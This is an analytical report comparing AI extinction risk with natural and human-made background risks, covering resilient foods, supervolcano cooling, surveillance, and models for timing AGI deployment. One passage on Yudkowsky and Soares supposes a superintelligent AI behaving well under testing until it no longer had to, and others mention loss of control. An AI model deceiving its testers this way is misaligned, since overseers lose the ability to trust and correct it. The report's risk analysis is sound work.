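In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI will soon improve itself without human direction. He compares such self-improvement with creating life from chemicals. Chemists can make many of the parts of a cell, but after seventy years they can't make the parts sustain one another. He also asks what training objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He grants that AI is producing remarkable mathematics, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but considers this different from inventing new concepts.

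Even if he is right, AI could become dangerous with people directing each improvement, and misuse requires no new concepts. His argument is also mainly about whether AGI will arrive soon. A later arrival would make an AI catastrophe this century less likely, but it wouldn't make AGI any safer to build.

LeCun expects developers to build AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems appear. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. *Why They Disagree* finds that the two agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

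Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* consider these harms more pressing. That may be a good reason to shift attention toward them, but it doesn't change the size of the extinction risk.

### The case that they are too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think almost everyone underestimates the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich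 food that people can now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy.

A superintelligence whose goals had drifted that far from its training would have other uses for the matter and energy that people need to live. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure to control a superintelligence might kill everyone who could learn from it.

The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect surprises but weak support for near-certainty. Developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI and retrain it before they release it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system smarter than its testers could behave well until it no longer had to.

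Part of the disagreement is about which outcome requires more conditions to be met. Thorstad sets out a six-step version of the argument for catastrophe. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe would be 26%. But if survival required six steps with the same chances, the chance of catastrophe would be 74%. Breaking any outcome into many necessary steps tends to make it look unlikely.

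Some of the estimates are also old. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mandel reports that between ChatGPT's release and July 2023, the Metaculus forecast for AI matching human intelligence by 2040 rose from 60% to 92%. A higher chance of AGI this century should raise any risk estimate that doesn't assume AGI will arrive. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

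### The Great Filter

The Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that keeps civilisations from spreading visibly through space, is a different reason to worry more about other dangers than about AI. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 27* point out that a runaway AI would be visible too, so if the filter still lies ahead, it is probably something else, perhaps a danger that strikes before AGI arrives.

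The argument works only if the filter lies ahead, and the dangers in the table look far too weak to be that filter. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that a billion civilisations have reached humanity's stage and none has spread. If we allow for an outcome with a one-in-ten probability, as with the survival record, each had at most about a 2.3-in-a-billion chance of getting through. If each instead faced Ord's combined risk from nuclear war and pathogens, 3.4% a century, about 30 million would survive 10,000 years. A reader of the notes made the same point without the numbers and concluded that the filter is more likely behind us.

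However, one philosophical argument suggests that the filter is ahead of us. It starts with two possible universes that seem equally likely at first, one in which a single civilisation reaches our stage and another in which a billion do and nearly all then die. Someone who reasons as though they were a random pick from all possible observers will think the second is a billion times more likely, because it contains a billion times as many civilisations like ours. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid, and one reason to doubt it is that it draws such an enormous conclusion from so little evidence.

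Even if the filter lies ahead, AI could be part of it, since an AI might kill its makers and then stop. An AI that did spread might also be hard to see. If it travelled at nearly the speed of light, we would see it only shortly before it arrived, and there might be no one left to observe it in the places it had already reached.

A filter ahead of us wouldn't be a reason to hurry towards AGI either. Other civilisations could have tried to protect themselves by building it, yet none has visibly spread. Perhaps they all died before they could build AGI, or perhaps building it didn't save them. Another reader of the notes raised a third possibility, that a well-behaved AI might choose not to spread to other stars.

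## Whether AGI would lower the other risks, and what else could

An aligned AGI would probably reduce some dangers much more than others, though the comparison so far has generously assumed that it would end them all as soon as it arrived. People fail to prevent a disaster because they don't know how, because the work is slow and expensive, or because they can't agree to do it. Greater intelligence helps most when people lack the knowledge.

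Lake Nyos in Cameroon is a small example of how a safeguard can take much longer to carry out than to devise. In 1986, volcanic carbon dioxide escaped from the bottom of the lake and suffocated 1,700 people. Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023), in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*, recount that a scientist proposed in 1987 to let the gas out through pipes, and that engineers tested the idea with a garden hose in 1990. They finished degassing Nyos and a second lake in 2018. An AGI might have cut the four years between the disaster and the test to a day. It would have made much less difference to the next twenty-eight years, which people spent finding money, laying wider pipes and checking that each step was safe.

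### Cooling a supervolcano

The best-known plan for preventing a super-eruption has the same problem on a far larger scale. In 2015, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, led by the engineer Brian Wilcox, studied how to make Yellowstone safe. National Geographic's *Yellowstone Supervolcano Could Be an Energy Source. But Should It?* (2018) describes a plan in which engineers would drill wells around the edge of the national park and pump cold water into the hot rock. The water would come back at about 350 °C and drive turbines. Over time, the magma would become too stiff to rise. Science Focus' *How to stop a volcano* gives the drilling depth as 8 km.

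The team put the cost at $3.46 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Nasa has a $3.5bn plan to avert the catastrophic eruption*. The wells would yield 5 gigawatts of electricity, which Wilcox priced at about $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Selling it at that price would bring in about $4.4 billion a year, enough to recover the whole cost within a year. It seems more likely that the cost estimate is far too low than that the project is such an extraordinary bargain.

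Cooling Yellowstone's magma system would also take thousands of years, according to USGS's *Questions About Drilling at Yellowstone*, which puts the system's volume at more than 10,000 cubic kilometres. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cooling that much rock by 100 °C means removing about 2.5 × 10²¹ joules, four times the energy the world uses in a year. Generating 5 gigawatts of electricity would use perhaps 25 gigawatts of heat, and at that rate the cooling would take about 3,200 years. An AGI might design drills that work better in hot rock, but it couldn't change how slowly heat moves through the rock.

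Many more wells would speed up the cooling, but fast cooling may be dangerous. As magma crystallises, its dissolved gas collects in the remaining liquid and forms bubbles, which raise the pressure. Cassidy and colleagues cite work suggesting that rapid cooling could set off an eruption this way. Wilcox also warned against drilling into the top of the magma chamber, because the rock above it might become brittle and fracture.

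Drilling alone looks less risky. Geothermal engineers in Iceland, Hawaii and Kenya have accidentally drilled into magma five times without causing an eruption, although in Hawaii the magma rose 8 metres up the well. These accidents are weak evidence about a large magma chamber that is already close to erupting. Better models could answer much of the question, and an AGI could greatly help build them. Wilcox said it would be foolish to go ahead unless modelling showed that the chance of triggering an eruption was almost zero.

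Yellowstone may also be the wrong target. The USGS thinks that its magma is probably too crystalline for a very large eruption, and that the volcano may never have another super-eruption. Volcanologists don't know which volcanoes could produce the next one. Even successfully cooling Yellowstone might therefore remove very little of the world's super-eruption risk, and cooling every candidate would multiply the cost, time and political difficulty. American law bars geothermal plants from the park. In Italy, public fear of an eruption led a local authority to withdraw permission for a research well at Campi Flegrei, even though scientists had presented data to discount the risk.

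In *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions*, Denkenberger and Blair (2018) prefer to hold the magma down by adding weight above it. They calculate that a year's work on water dams, or fifteen years' work piling up soil, could delay an eruption by a century. Their figures could be off by a factor of ten, nobody has tried either method, and a delayed eruption might be more intense.

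Dealing with the sulphur after an eruption may be easier, because the same equipment would work for any volcano. Aircraft could spread a substance that makes the sulphate droplets clump together and fall sooner. Xu, Ribar and colleagues (2023), in *Possible Mitigation of Global Cooling due to Supervolcanic Eruption*, consider releasing fluorinated gases, which are powerful greenhouse gases, to offset the cooling. An AGI could improve the chemistry and the climate models. But someone would have to build the aircraft or stockpile the gases in advance, and overcorrecting could cause another abrupt change in the climate.

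Without AGI, people can still monitor dangerous volcanoes better and prepare to feed themselves after an eruption. Cassidy and colleagues think several billion dollars a year would be a good investment. If a super-eruption caused $50 trillion of damage once every 17,000 years, the average loss would be about $3 billion a year.

### The other dangers

| Danger | What an aligned AGI would have to do | Main obstacle | Best protection without AGI |
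|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Forecast eruptions, cool magma or clear sulphur from the air | Physical work | Monitoring, resilient foods |
| Asteroids | Find the remaining large ones and deflect any on course to hit | Physical work | Telescope surveys, deflection missions |
| Nuclear war | Help rival states disarm, or keep them from fighting | Political agreement | Arms control, taking missiles off high alert |
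| Pandemics | Spot a new pathogen and supply a treatment before it spreads | Knowledge, then testing and manufacturing | Pathogen detection, vaccines, closed borders on islands |
| Resource limits | Invent substitutes and cheaper clean energy | Knowledge, then construction | Recycling, charging for shared resources |

AGI would do little to reduce the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have already found nearly all the large ones, and finding the few that remain mostly takes telescopes. In 2022, NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Deflecting a 10 km asteroid would take a far bigger push, or a much earlier one.

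AGI could help more with pandemics, because much of the problem is a lack of knowledge. It could use a pathogen's genes to work out how the pathogen infects people, and design a drug or vaccine against it. But design is already the quick part. In January 2020, Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. An AGI that could reliably predict side effects might shorten the trials, but people would still have to accept the vaccine. Jehn and colleagues cite evidence that trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption were key predictors of how well countries did early in the pandemic.

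Governments already know how to take missiles off high alert and dismantle warheads, the two measures that Wilson and colleagues name for reducing nuclear risk, so lack of knowledge is hardly the obstacle. An AGI could help inspectors verify a treaty, help negotiators find terms that both sides prefer, and perhaps catch false alarms. But an aligned AGI will help its overseers keep their weapons if they want to. Without an agreement, ending the danger would mean disarming other countries by force or threat.

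Resource limits resemble pandemics more than nuclear war, in that an AGI could help by inventing new technology, such as cheaper batteries or a substitute for a scarce metal. But companies would still need years to build the mines and power stations, and governments would still have to regulate fishing in overfished seas.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* mentions a more ambitious protection, in which a superintelligence settles space so that civilisation could survive the destruction of the Earth. That would take an enormous amount of construction, because a colony that depended on supplies from Earth would not survive long without them.

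Islands are a much cheaper refuge. Wilson and colleagues used a climate reconstruction to compare 30 large islands with places at the same latitude on the nearest continent after the Tambora eruption. In 1816, the islands were on average 0.39 °C cooler than in a quiet period before the eruption, while places 1,000 km inland were 0.57 °C cooler. Islands in the Southern Hemisphere cooled least. Of the 12 islands with records of food supply, people still went hungry on at least four, all in the North Atlantic. Isolation protects an island from a pandemic but makes it harder to replace imported fuel and machinery.

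### Food without sunlight

A nuclear war, a super-eruption and a large asteroid impact could all starve people by blocking sunlight, so one protection can cover all three. The world stores about half a year's food. Storing enough for five to ten years would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished now. An alternative is to produce resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

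Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared spending on these foods with spending on AGI safety. They measured how much each dollar would raise the expected value of humanity's long-term future. Nearly every input was uncertain, so they gave each one a range and ran the calculation 32,000 times with different values from those ranges. They did this with two sets of inputs, one based partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes and the other chosen by Sandberg.

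| | Survey inputs | Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future's value that such a war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparing resilient foods would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Value of the next dollar, compared with AGI safety | 400 times (98% likely to be better) | 100 times (99%) |
| Value of the hundred-millionth dollar, compared with AGI safety | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

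For AGI safety, they estimated that doubling the total work would prevent about 3% of the bad outcomes, and that funding one more researcher for a career would cost $6 million. They estimated that resilient foods were more cost-effective, largely because people had spent less than $1 million on preparing them for a catastrophe, so the cheapest and most useful steps remained, such as making sure governments know these foods exist.

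The survey is weak evidence. Only 8 of 32 researchers replied. Two of them had co-written the study, and four had ties to ALLFED, an organisation that works on resilient foods. The study acknowledges that this could bias the results in favour of the foods.

The advantage also depends on nuclear war doing great damage to the long-term future. Even Sandberg's inputs imply that nuclear war would destroy about 2.8% of the future's expected value over a century, 28 times Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1%. With Ord's figures for both nuclear war and AI, the next dollar spent on foods would still do about twice as much good as a dollar spent on AGI safety, but the hundred-millionth dollar would do less than a tenth as much. This adjustment is rough because the study also counts subtler harms that Ord does not, such as survivors having worse values.

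In Sandberg's inputs, the preparations stay useful for about 75 years. The study notes that AGI would end that period early, either by destroying humanity or by providing better protection. AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that 75 years now looks too long. A backup food supply might also make leaders less afraid of nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter was one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal. To account for this, the study reduces the benefit by only 4% with the survey inputs and 0.4% with Sandberg's.

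The study compares resilient foods with making AGI safe, so it can't settle whether anyone should build AGI. But it identifies resilient foods as a protection against several background risks, and work on them would cost roughly $100 million and could start now. The case for them also doesn't depend on the distant future. The study cites an estimate that preparing for a 10% loss of world food production would save lives at $0.20 to $400 each.

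### How AI adds to the same dangers

AI can also make some of these dangers worse, even if it does exactly what its users want. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could let terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids on a scale that only great powers could manage before.

In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got about 22% right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44%.

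But answering questions is easier than doing the work. In a randomised trial the same year, the research group Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out tasks in a laboratory. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily have been due to chance, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish. However, today's models are much more capable than the ones in the trial, so the result is only weak reassurance now.

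AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Submarine-based missiles are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy in a first strike because submarines are hard to find. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the US Navy had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines.

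This is a scenario rather than a forecast. Someone would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans. The need for such physical work limits this threat, as it limits AGI's power to protect people. But a government that expects to lose its deterrent may act before the sensors exist. Security leaders interviewed by Pruet and colleagues also worried that AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make leaders think they would lose little by going to war.

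Countries might fight over who gets AGI first, whether or not it is aligned. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think countries could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, much as the threat of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. But an attack on a data centre could escalate into a wider war.

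A modest increase in the risk of war would cancel the benefit. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. If competition over AGI added four percentage points to that, the added risk would outweigh any reduction in nuclear risk from AGI this century, even if AGI ended the danger on the day it arrived.

### Developing protection first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. It is the main alternative to building AGI first and relying on it for protection. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends it as a way to reduce every source of existential risk. For pandemics, it would mean improving vaccines and pathogen detection before the tools for designing viruses become cheap and common. For AI, it could mean favouring specialised systems over general ones.

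Specialised AI already does some of the work that people hope AGI will do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs and vaccines, and it cannot run a company or write a computer virus. But specialised and general AI are becoming harder to tell apart, according to Pruet and colleagues. They reported in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events, which could give earlier warning of a war or an epidemic. This ability came from the same advances that produced general-purpose models.

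Critics object that the world may not be capable of the coordination this strategy requires. A country that slows down alone may let its rivals get ahead. This is a serious objection to slowing a technology, which takes agreement among everyone who could develop it, but not to speeding up protective ones, which anyone with enough money can do. ALLFED, for example, was able to study mushrooms without a treaty. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise screen for known pathogens without waiting for every competitor, though a determined buyer could then go to a company that doesn't screen.

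Speeding up protective technologies raises a different problem, because many of them can also do harm. A system that predicts how a virus will evolve could help someone design a vaccine that keeps working, or a virus that escapes existing vaccines. Food that grows in the dark is much harder to misuse, which is a reason to fund it before technologies that are easier to misuse.

### Dangers that might require surveillance

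*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that the strongest reason to build AGI sooner is that future technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology and nanotechnology, might let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One hypothetical example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom hypothesises that if invention continues, civilisation will eventually draw a black ball and will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at policing individuals and governing relations between countries.

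Ordinary policing might not be enough to prevent a catastrophic attack. Suppose a million people could each make a weapon capable of destroying civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 63%. If police stopped 99% of attempts, the yearly chance of a successful attack would fall to about 1%, but the chance over a century would still be about 63%.

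Bostrom describes one extreme remedy, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. An AGI could run such a system far more thoroughly than people could, and could also check that governments kept their agreements. But people would lose an enormous amount of freedom, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow.

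Even if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, it only partly supports building AGI. The monitoring he describes would need only AI that can recognise suspicious behaviour in a video. AGI would also speed up invention, including the invention of any technology that would by default destroy civilisation. An aligned AGI might find gentler defences than monitoring, such as ways to clean indoor air so well that a new virus could hardly spread. But nobody knows whether defences would keep up with weapons that don't exist yet.

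Surveillance on this scale would also require countries that distrust one another to accept the same system. If one country built AGI first, the others would have to let that country's system monitor their citizens, or refuse and risk conflict.

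## When waiting for safer AGI lowers total risk

Even if an aligned AGI would protect people from pandemics and dangerous new inventions, they still have to decide when to build it. The case for building it soon depends on premise 4, that waiting does not reduce the risk from AGI faster than background risk accumulates. In 2021, Damon Binder used a very simple model to turn this premise into a rule.

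### Binder's rule

Let d be the background hazard rate, and let r(T) be the transition risk, the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe if people deploy it in year T. Humanity has to survive T years of background risk and then the deployment. The chance of surviving T years at a constant hazard rate is e^(−dT), so the chance of coming through both is

P(T) = e^(−dT) × (1 − r(T)).

Waiting lowers e^(−dT) but raises 1 − r(T), the chance of a safe deployment, if safety work succeeds. Differentiating P and dividing by P gives its proportional rate of change:

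P′/P = (1 − r)′/(1 − r) − d.

Waiting lowers total risk as long as the chance of a safe deployment is growing proportionally faster than d, the annual background risk. The best time to deploy is when the two rates are equal. Suppose the chance of a safe deployment is 90% and another year's work would raise it to 90.9%. That is a relative increase of 1%, so waiting is better unless the background risk is above 1% a year.

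To get a threshold, Binder assumes that r falls exponentially at a rate g. If g is 0.1, safety work removes slightly less than a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting stops paying when gr/(1 − r) = d, which gives

r = d/(d + g).

If the background risk (d) is 0.1% a year and a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk from AGI (g = 0.1), waiting lowers total risk only when the risk from AGI is above about 1%. When that risk is 10%, a year's work removes about one percentage point, ten times the background risk for that year. The reduction falls to about a tenth of a point when the risk from AGI is 1%, about equal to the background risk.

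The threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous AGI is today, but the time needed to reach it does. The table assumes that AGI deployed today would carry a 10% risk and that g is 0.1. Deploying immediately would give a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe in every row.

| Yearly background risk | Where the figure comes from | Deploy when AGI risk falls to | Wait | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe |
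|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | Natural hazards alone, on Ord's estimate | 0.001% | 92 years | 99.99% |
| 0.0012% | Nuclear war and pathogens, superforecasters | 0.012% | 67 years | 99.9% |
| 0.035% | Nuclear war and pathogens, Ord | 0.34% | 34 years | 98.5% |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 1% | Illustration | 9% | 1 year | 90.0% |

If supervolcanoes, asteroids and other natural hazards were the only dangers we wanted AGI to protect us from, it would be worth waiting most of a century for safer AGI. Background risk justifies hurrying only if it is far higher than most estimates in the earlier sections.

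In the 0.1% row, deploying too early also does much more harm than deploying too late. Skipping the 23-year wait lowers humanity's chances by 6.7 percentage points, while doubling it to 46 years lowers them by only 1.3. Waiting is better than deploying at once unless the wait exceeds about 105 years.

Binder's model assumes that an aligned AGI would end all background risk immediately, that safety keeps improving, and that one decision-maker chooses the date for everyone. It also leaves out the benefit of an AGI curing diseases thirty years sooner. Bostrom's 2026 models count such benefits to people now alive and usually support shorter waits.

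### How fast would AGI get safer?

The least certain number in the rule is g. Nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, so the available figures are guesses (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord's 10% estimate was too low because it already allowed for a lot of future safety work, and 90% seemed too high because researchers had made some progress. McAleese then guessed that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point of this risk, so the problem would take roughly 50 years to solve.

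McAleese compared this with Ord's estimates of the state risks from nature, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics. These total about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. The total over that time would be about 3%.

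The comparison favours waiting even more under Binder's rule. If a year's delay raises the chance of a safe deployment from 50% to 51%, that is a 2% relative improvement, so the background risk would have to reach about 2% a year before waiting stopped lowering total risk. The conclusion would still hold if McAleese's guess about safety progress were hundreds of times too high.

Other dangerous technologies make waiting riskier. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks add up to about 8% this century, not far below his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, they would raise the background risk to about 0.09% a year, still far below 2%. But the risk may rise suddenly. A new way of making pathogens, for example, might add nothing until 2040 and then several percentage points within a year or two. McAleese also expected alignment research to bring diminishing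 returns, so that each year of waiting would eventually reduce AGI risk by less than the risk other technologies posed that year. A delay of hundreds of years would therefore be a mistake, even though a shorter one would not.

An earlier calculation slightly favored speeding up AI. *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, used figures from the 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom. The median respondent had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of it from AI. Spreading the other 14 points over 85 years gives about 0.16 points a year. Bringing AI forward by a year would avoid that much risk if a safe AI ended those other dangers. If twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each year of speeding up would add 0.125 points on average, slightly less than it would avoid.

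The result is very nearly a tie, however. If the halving happens at a steady proportional rate, the early years of research achieve more than the later ones, and by Binder's rule it is better to wait about three years before deploying. The post expressed little confidence in the survey's numbers and described the result as highly sensitive to them.

The result depends mostly on how large AI risk is compared with other risks. In the 2008 survey, it was about a third of the other risks combined. In the three sets of estimates earlier in this report, it was about two to four times the other listed risks. With these higher ratios, speeding up AI by a year would reduce total risk only if it raised AI risk by less than about 0.3% to 0.6% of its current level. If waiting twenty years would halve AI risk, the average reduction would be 2.5% of the current level per year, so the same method would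 clearly favour waiting.

The next table varies the rate of safety progress, again starting from a 10% risk, with background risk at 0.1% a year.

| Share of the remaining AGI risk removed each year | Deploy when AGI risk falls to | Wait | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.1% | 5 years | 99.4% |
| About 10% | 1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 2.5% | 3.8% | 38 years | 92.5% |
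| 1% | 9.1% | 10 years | 90.0% |
| 0.5% | 10% (deploy at once) | None | 90.0% |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety progress is fairly slow. Very fast progress soon leaves little to gain from waiting longer, and waiting at all brings little benefit if progress is very slow. Bostrom found the same pattern in his own models.

Waiting is worthwhile here if research cuts the remaining risk by more than about 0.9% each year, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If the background risk is Ord's figure for nuclear war and pathogens, 0.3% a year would be enough. But when progress is only just above the minimum, waiting barely improves humanity's chances. In the 1% row, a ten-year wait improves them by about 0.05 percentage points, which other considerations could easily outweigh.

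Gan's main scenario is close to the top row. It uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies go through this period at full speed, in 18 months, and about 40% under a strict safety regime. Gan treats that regime as a twelve-month pause. To have that effect, a pause would need safety research to remove about 8% of the later danger each month, or 64% in a year. McAleese's guess amounts to a reduction of about 2% in the first year.

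People close to the research also disagree about how much time safety work needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project to Amodei's follow-up essay, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei's view fits the top row of the table, which favours waiting five years, and Lifland's fits a row further down, which favours waiting decades.

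### Going first with AGI

Bostrom's 2003 argument concerns the order in which dangerous technologies arrive, which a constant yearly background risk doesn't capture. Ord's estimates can replace the invented numbers used earlier to illustrate it. If AGI carries a 10% risk and other technologies carry the 8% that McAleese derived, then facing the other technologies without AGI's help, and AGI afterwards, gives a 17.2% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.90 × 0.92). Building AGI first is therefore safer only if its risk, including any added by haste, stays below 17.2%.

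Haste can therefore add up to 7.2 percentage points to AGI risk before total risk exceeds that of the original order, but this limit may not allow AGI to come much sooner. If AGI risk falls at the rate g = 0.1, deploying AGI 5.4 years sooner raises its risk from 10% to 17.2%. Overtaking a technology due ten years before AGI would raise AGI risk to about 27%, which is much worse than facing both dangers in the original order.

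Hurrying AGI also doesn't reduce the risk from another technology if AGI would have come first anyway. In GiveWell's example, advanced AI arrives in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, arrives in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2045 wouldn't reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI would already have been available to deal with it. The earlier date would help only with technologies due between about 2045 and 2050, and predicting arrival dates that precisely is very hard.

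The window is even narrower if AGI offers only partial protection. If it cut the 8% risk to 4%, AGI's own risk would have to stay below 13.75%, and people could bring it forward by only about three years. McAleese preferred differential technological development because slowing the other technology by a few years could also let AGI arrive first, without making AGI more dangerous.

### If safety progress stalls or comes late

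If safety research achieves nothing, waiting only adds background risk. Under Binder's rule, deploying at once is then the better choice, however dangerous AGI is. Never building AGI is the worse choice over a long enough period for the same reason.

If safety research is useless, slowing down can do harm even without other dangers. In Gan's scenario, limiting the computing power for AI research so that the 18-month period takes 30 months then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies run dangerous models for longer and learn nothing from it. But some of the danger may come from training each new model rather than running it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) shows that if this danger is proportional to the pace of development, the pace has no direct effect on the total danger. If running several experiments at once is riskier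 than running them one after another, slowing down can reduce the danger even when nobody learns how to make the next model safer.

Waiting can still lower total risk if safety research partly stalls, but the best wait is shorter. Suppose research can bring AGI risk down towards 5% but never below it. With g at 0.1 and background risk at 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 17 years instead of 23. By then AGI risk has fallen to 5.9%, and humanity's chance of survival is 92.5%, compared with 90% from deploying immediately.

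Safety research might also be much more productive once researchers can study systems that are almost AGI. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, with weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a long slowdown. If so, the timing of a pause matters a great deal.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that AGI risk stays at 10% for ten years, until near-AGI systems exist, and that research then removes 63% of the remaining risk each year. Background risk is 0.1% a year throughout.

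| Plan | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Reach near-AGI in 10 years and deploy immediately | 89.1% |
| Reach near-AGI in 10 years, then pause for 4.6 years | 98.5% |
| Take 20 years to reach near-AGI, then pause for 4.6 years | 97.5% |

The pause at the end accounts for nearly all the benefit, while the slower approach adds one percentage point of risk. Someone applying Binder's rule year by year would miss the benefit of waiting, because nothing improves during the first ten years. Binder acknowledged that the rule can lead to deployment just before a period of rapid progress, because it compares deploying now only with waiting slightly longer.

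But near-AGI systems may also be dangerous. Bostrom worries that they could give more people the ability to make bioweapons, or could set off a major war. If they raised the background risk to 5% a year, the best pause in this example would shrink to about nine months, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to 90.9%, less than two percentage points better than with immediate deployment. A plan to hurry to near-AGI and stop there also assumes that people will be able to halt development at that point.

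Gan's results give some reason to pause before the last moment. The main scenario covers 18 months, starting when AI can automate all software engineering. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, but the best time for a year-long pause devoted to safety is right at the start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. That remains the best time even if safety research is three times as productive on the strongest models. The best time moves to about month nine only if half of the earlier safety knowledge also stops being useful as models improve, and pausing then lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing immediately. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and they don't show whether to slow down before the 18 months begin.

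AI may be doing much of the safety research by then, which could greatly raise g. But *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* argues that even AIs doing this research need enough time to make each generation safe before the next one arrives.

### If AGI leaves some dangers in place

An aligned AGI would probably not end all background risk, as the difficulty of cooling volcanoes and disarming nuclear powers suggests. Binder's rule needs only a small change to allow for this. Suppose a share k of the background risk continues after deployment, and consider humanity's chances up to some distant year H. They are

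e^(−dT) × (1 − r(T)) × e^(−kd(H − T)).

Collecting the terms that contain T gives e^(−(1 − k)dT) × (1 − r(T)), multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on when people deploy. This is the original formula with (1 − k)d in place of d, so only the part of the background risk that AGI would remove affects the choice of date.

If AGI removed half of a 0.1% yearly risk, people should wait until its own risk had fallen to 0.5% rather than 1%, which would take 30 years instead of 23. If it removed only a tenth, they should wait about 46 years. If AGI created as much new danger as it removed, waiting would lower total risk for as long as safety kept improving.

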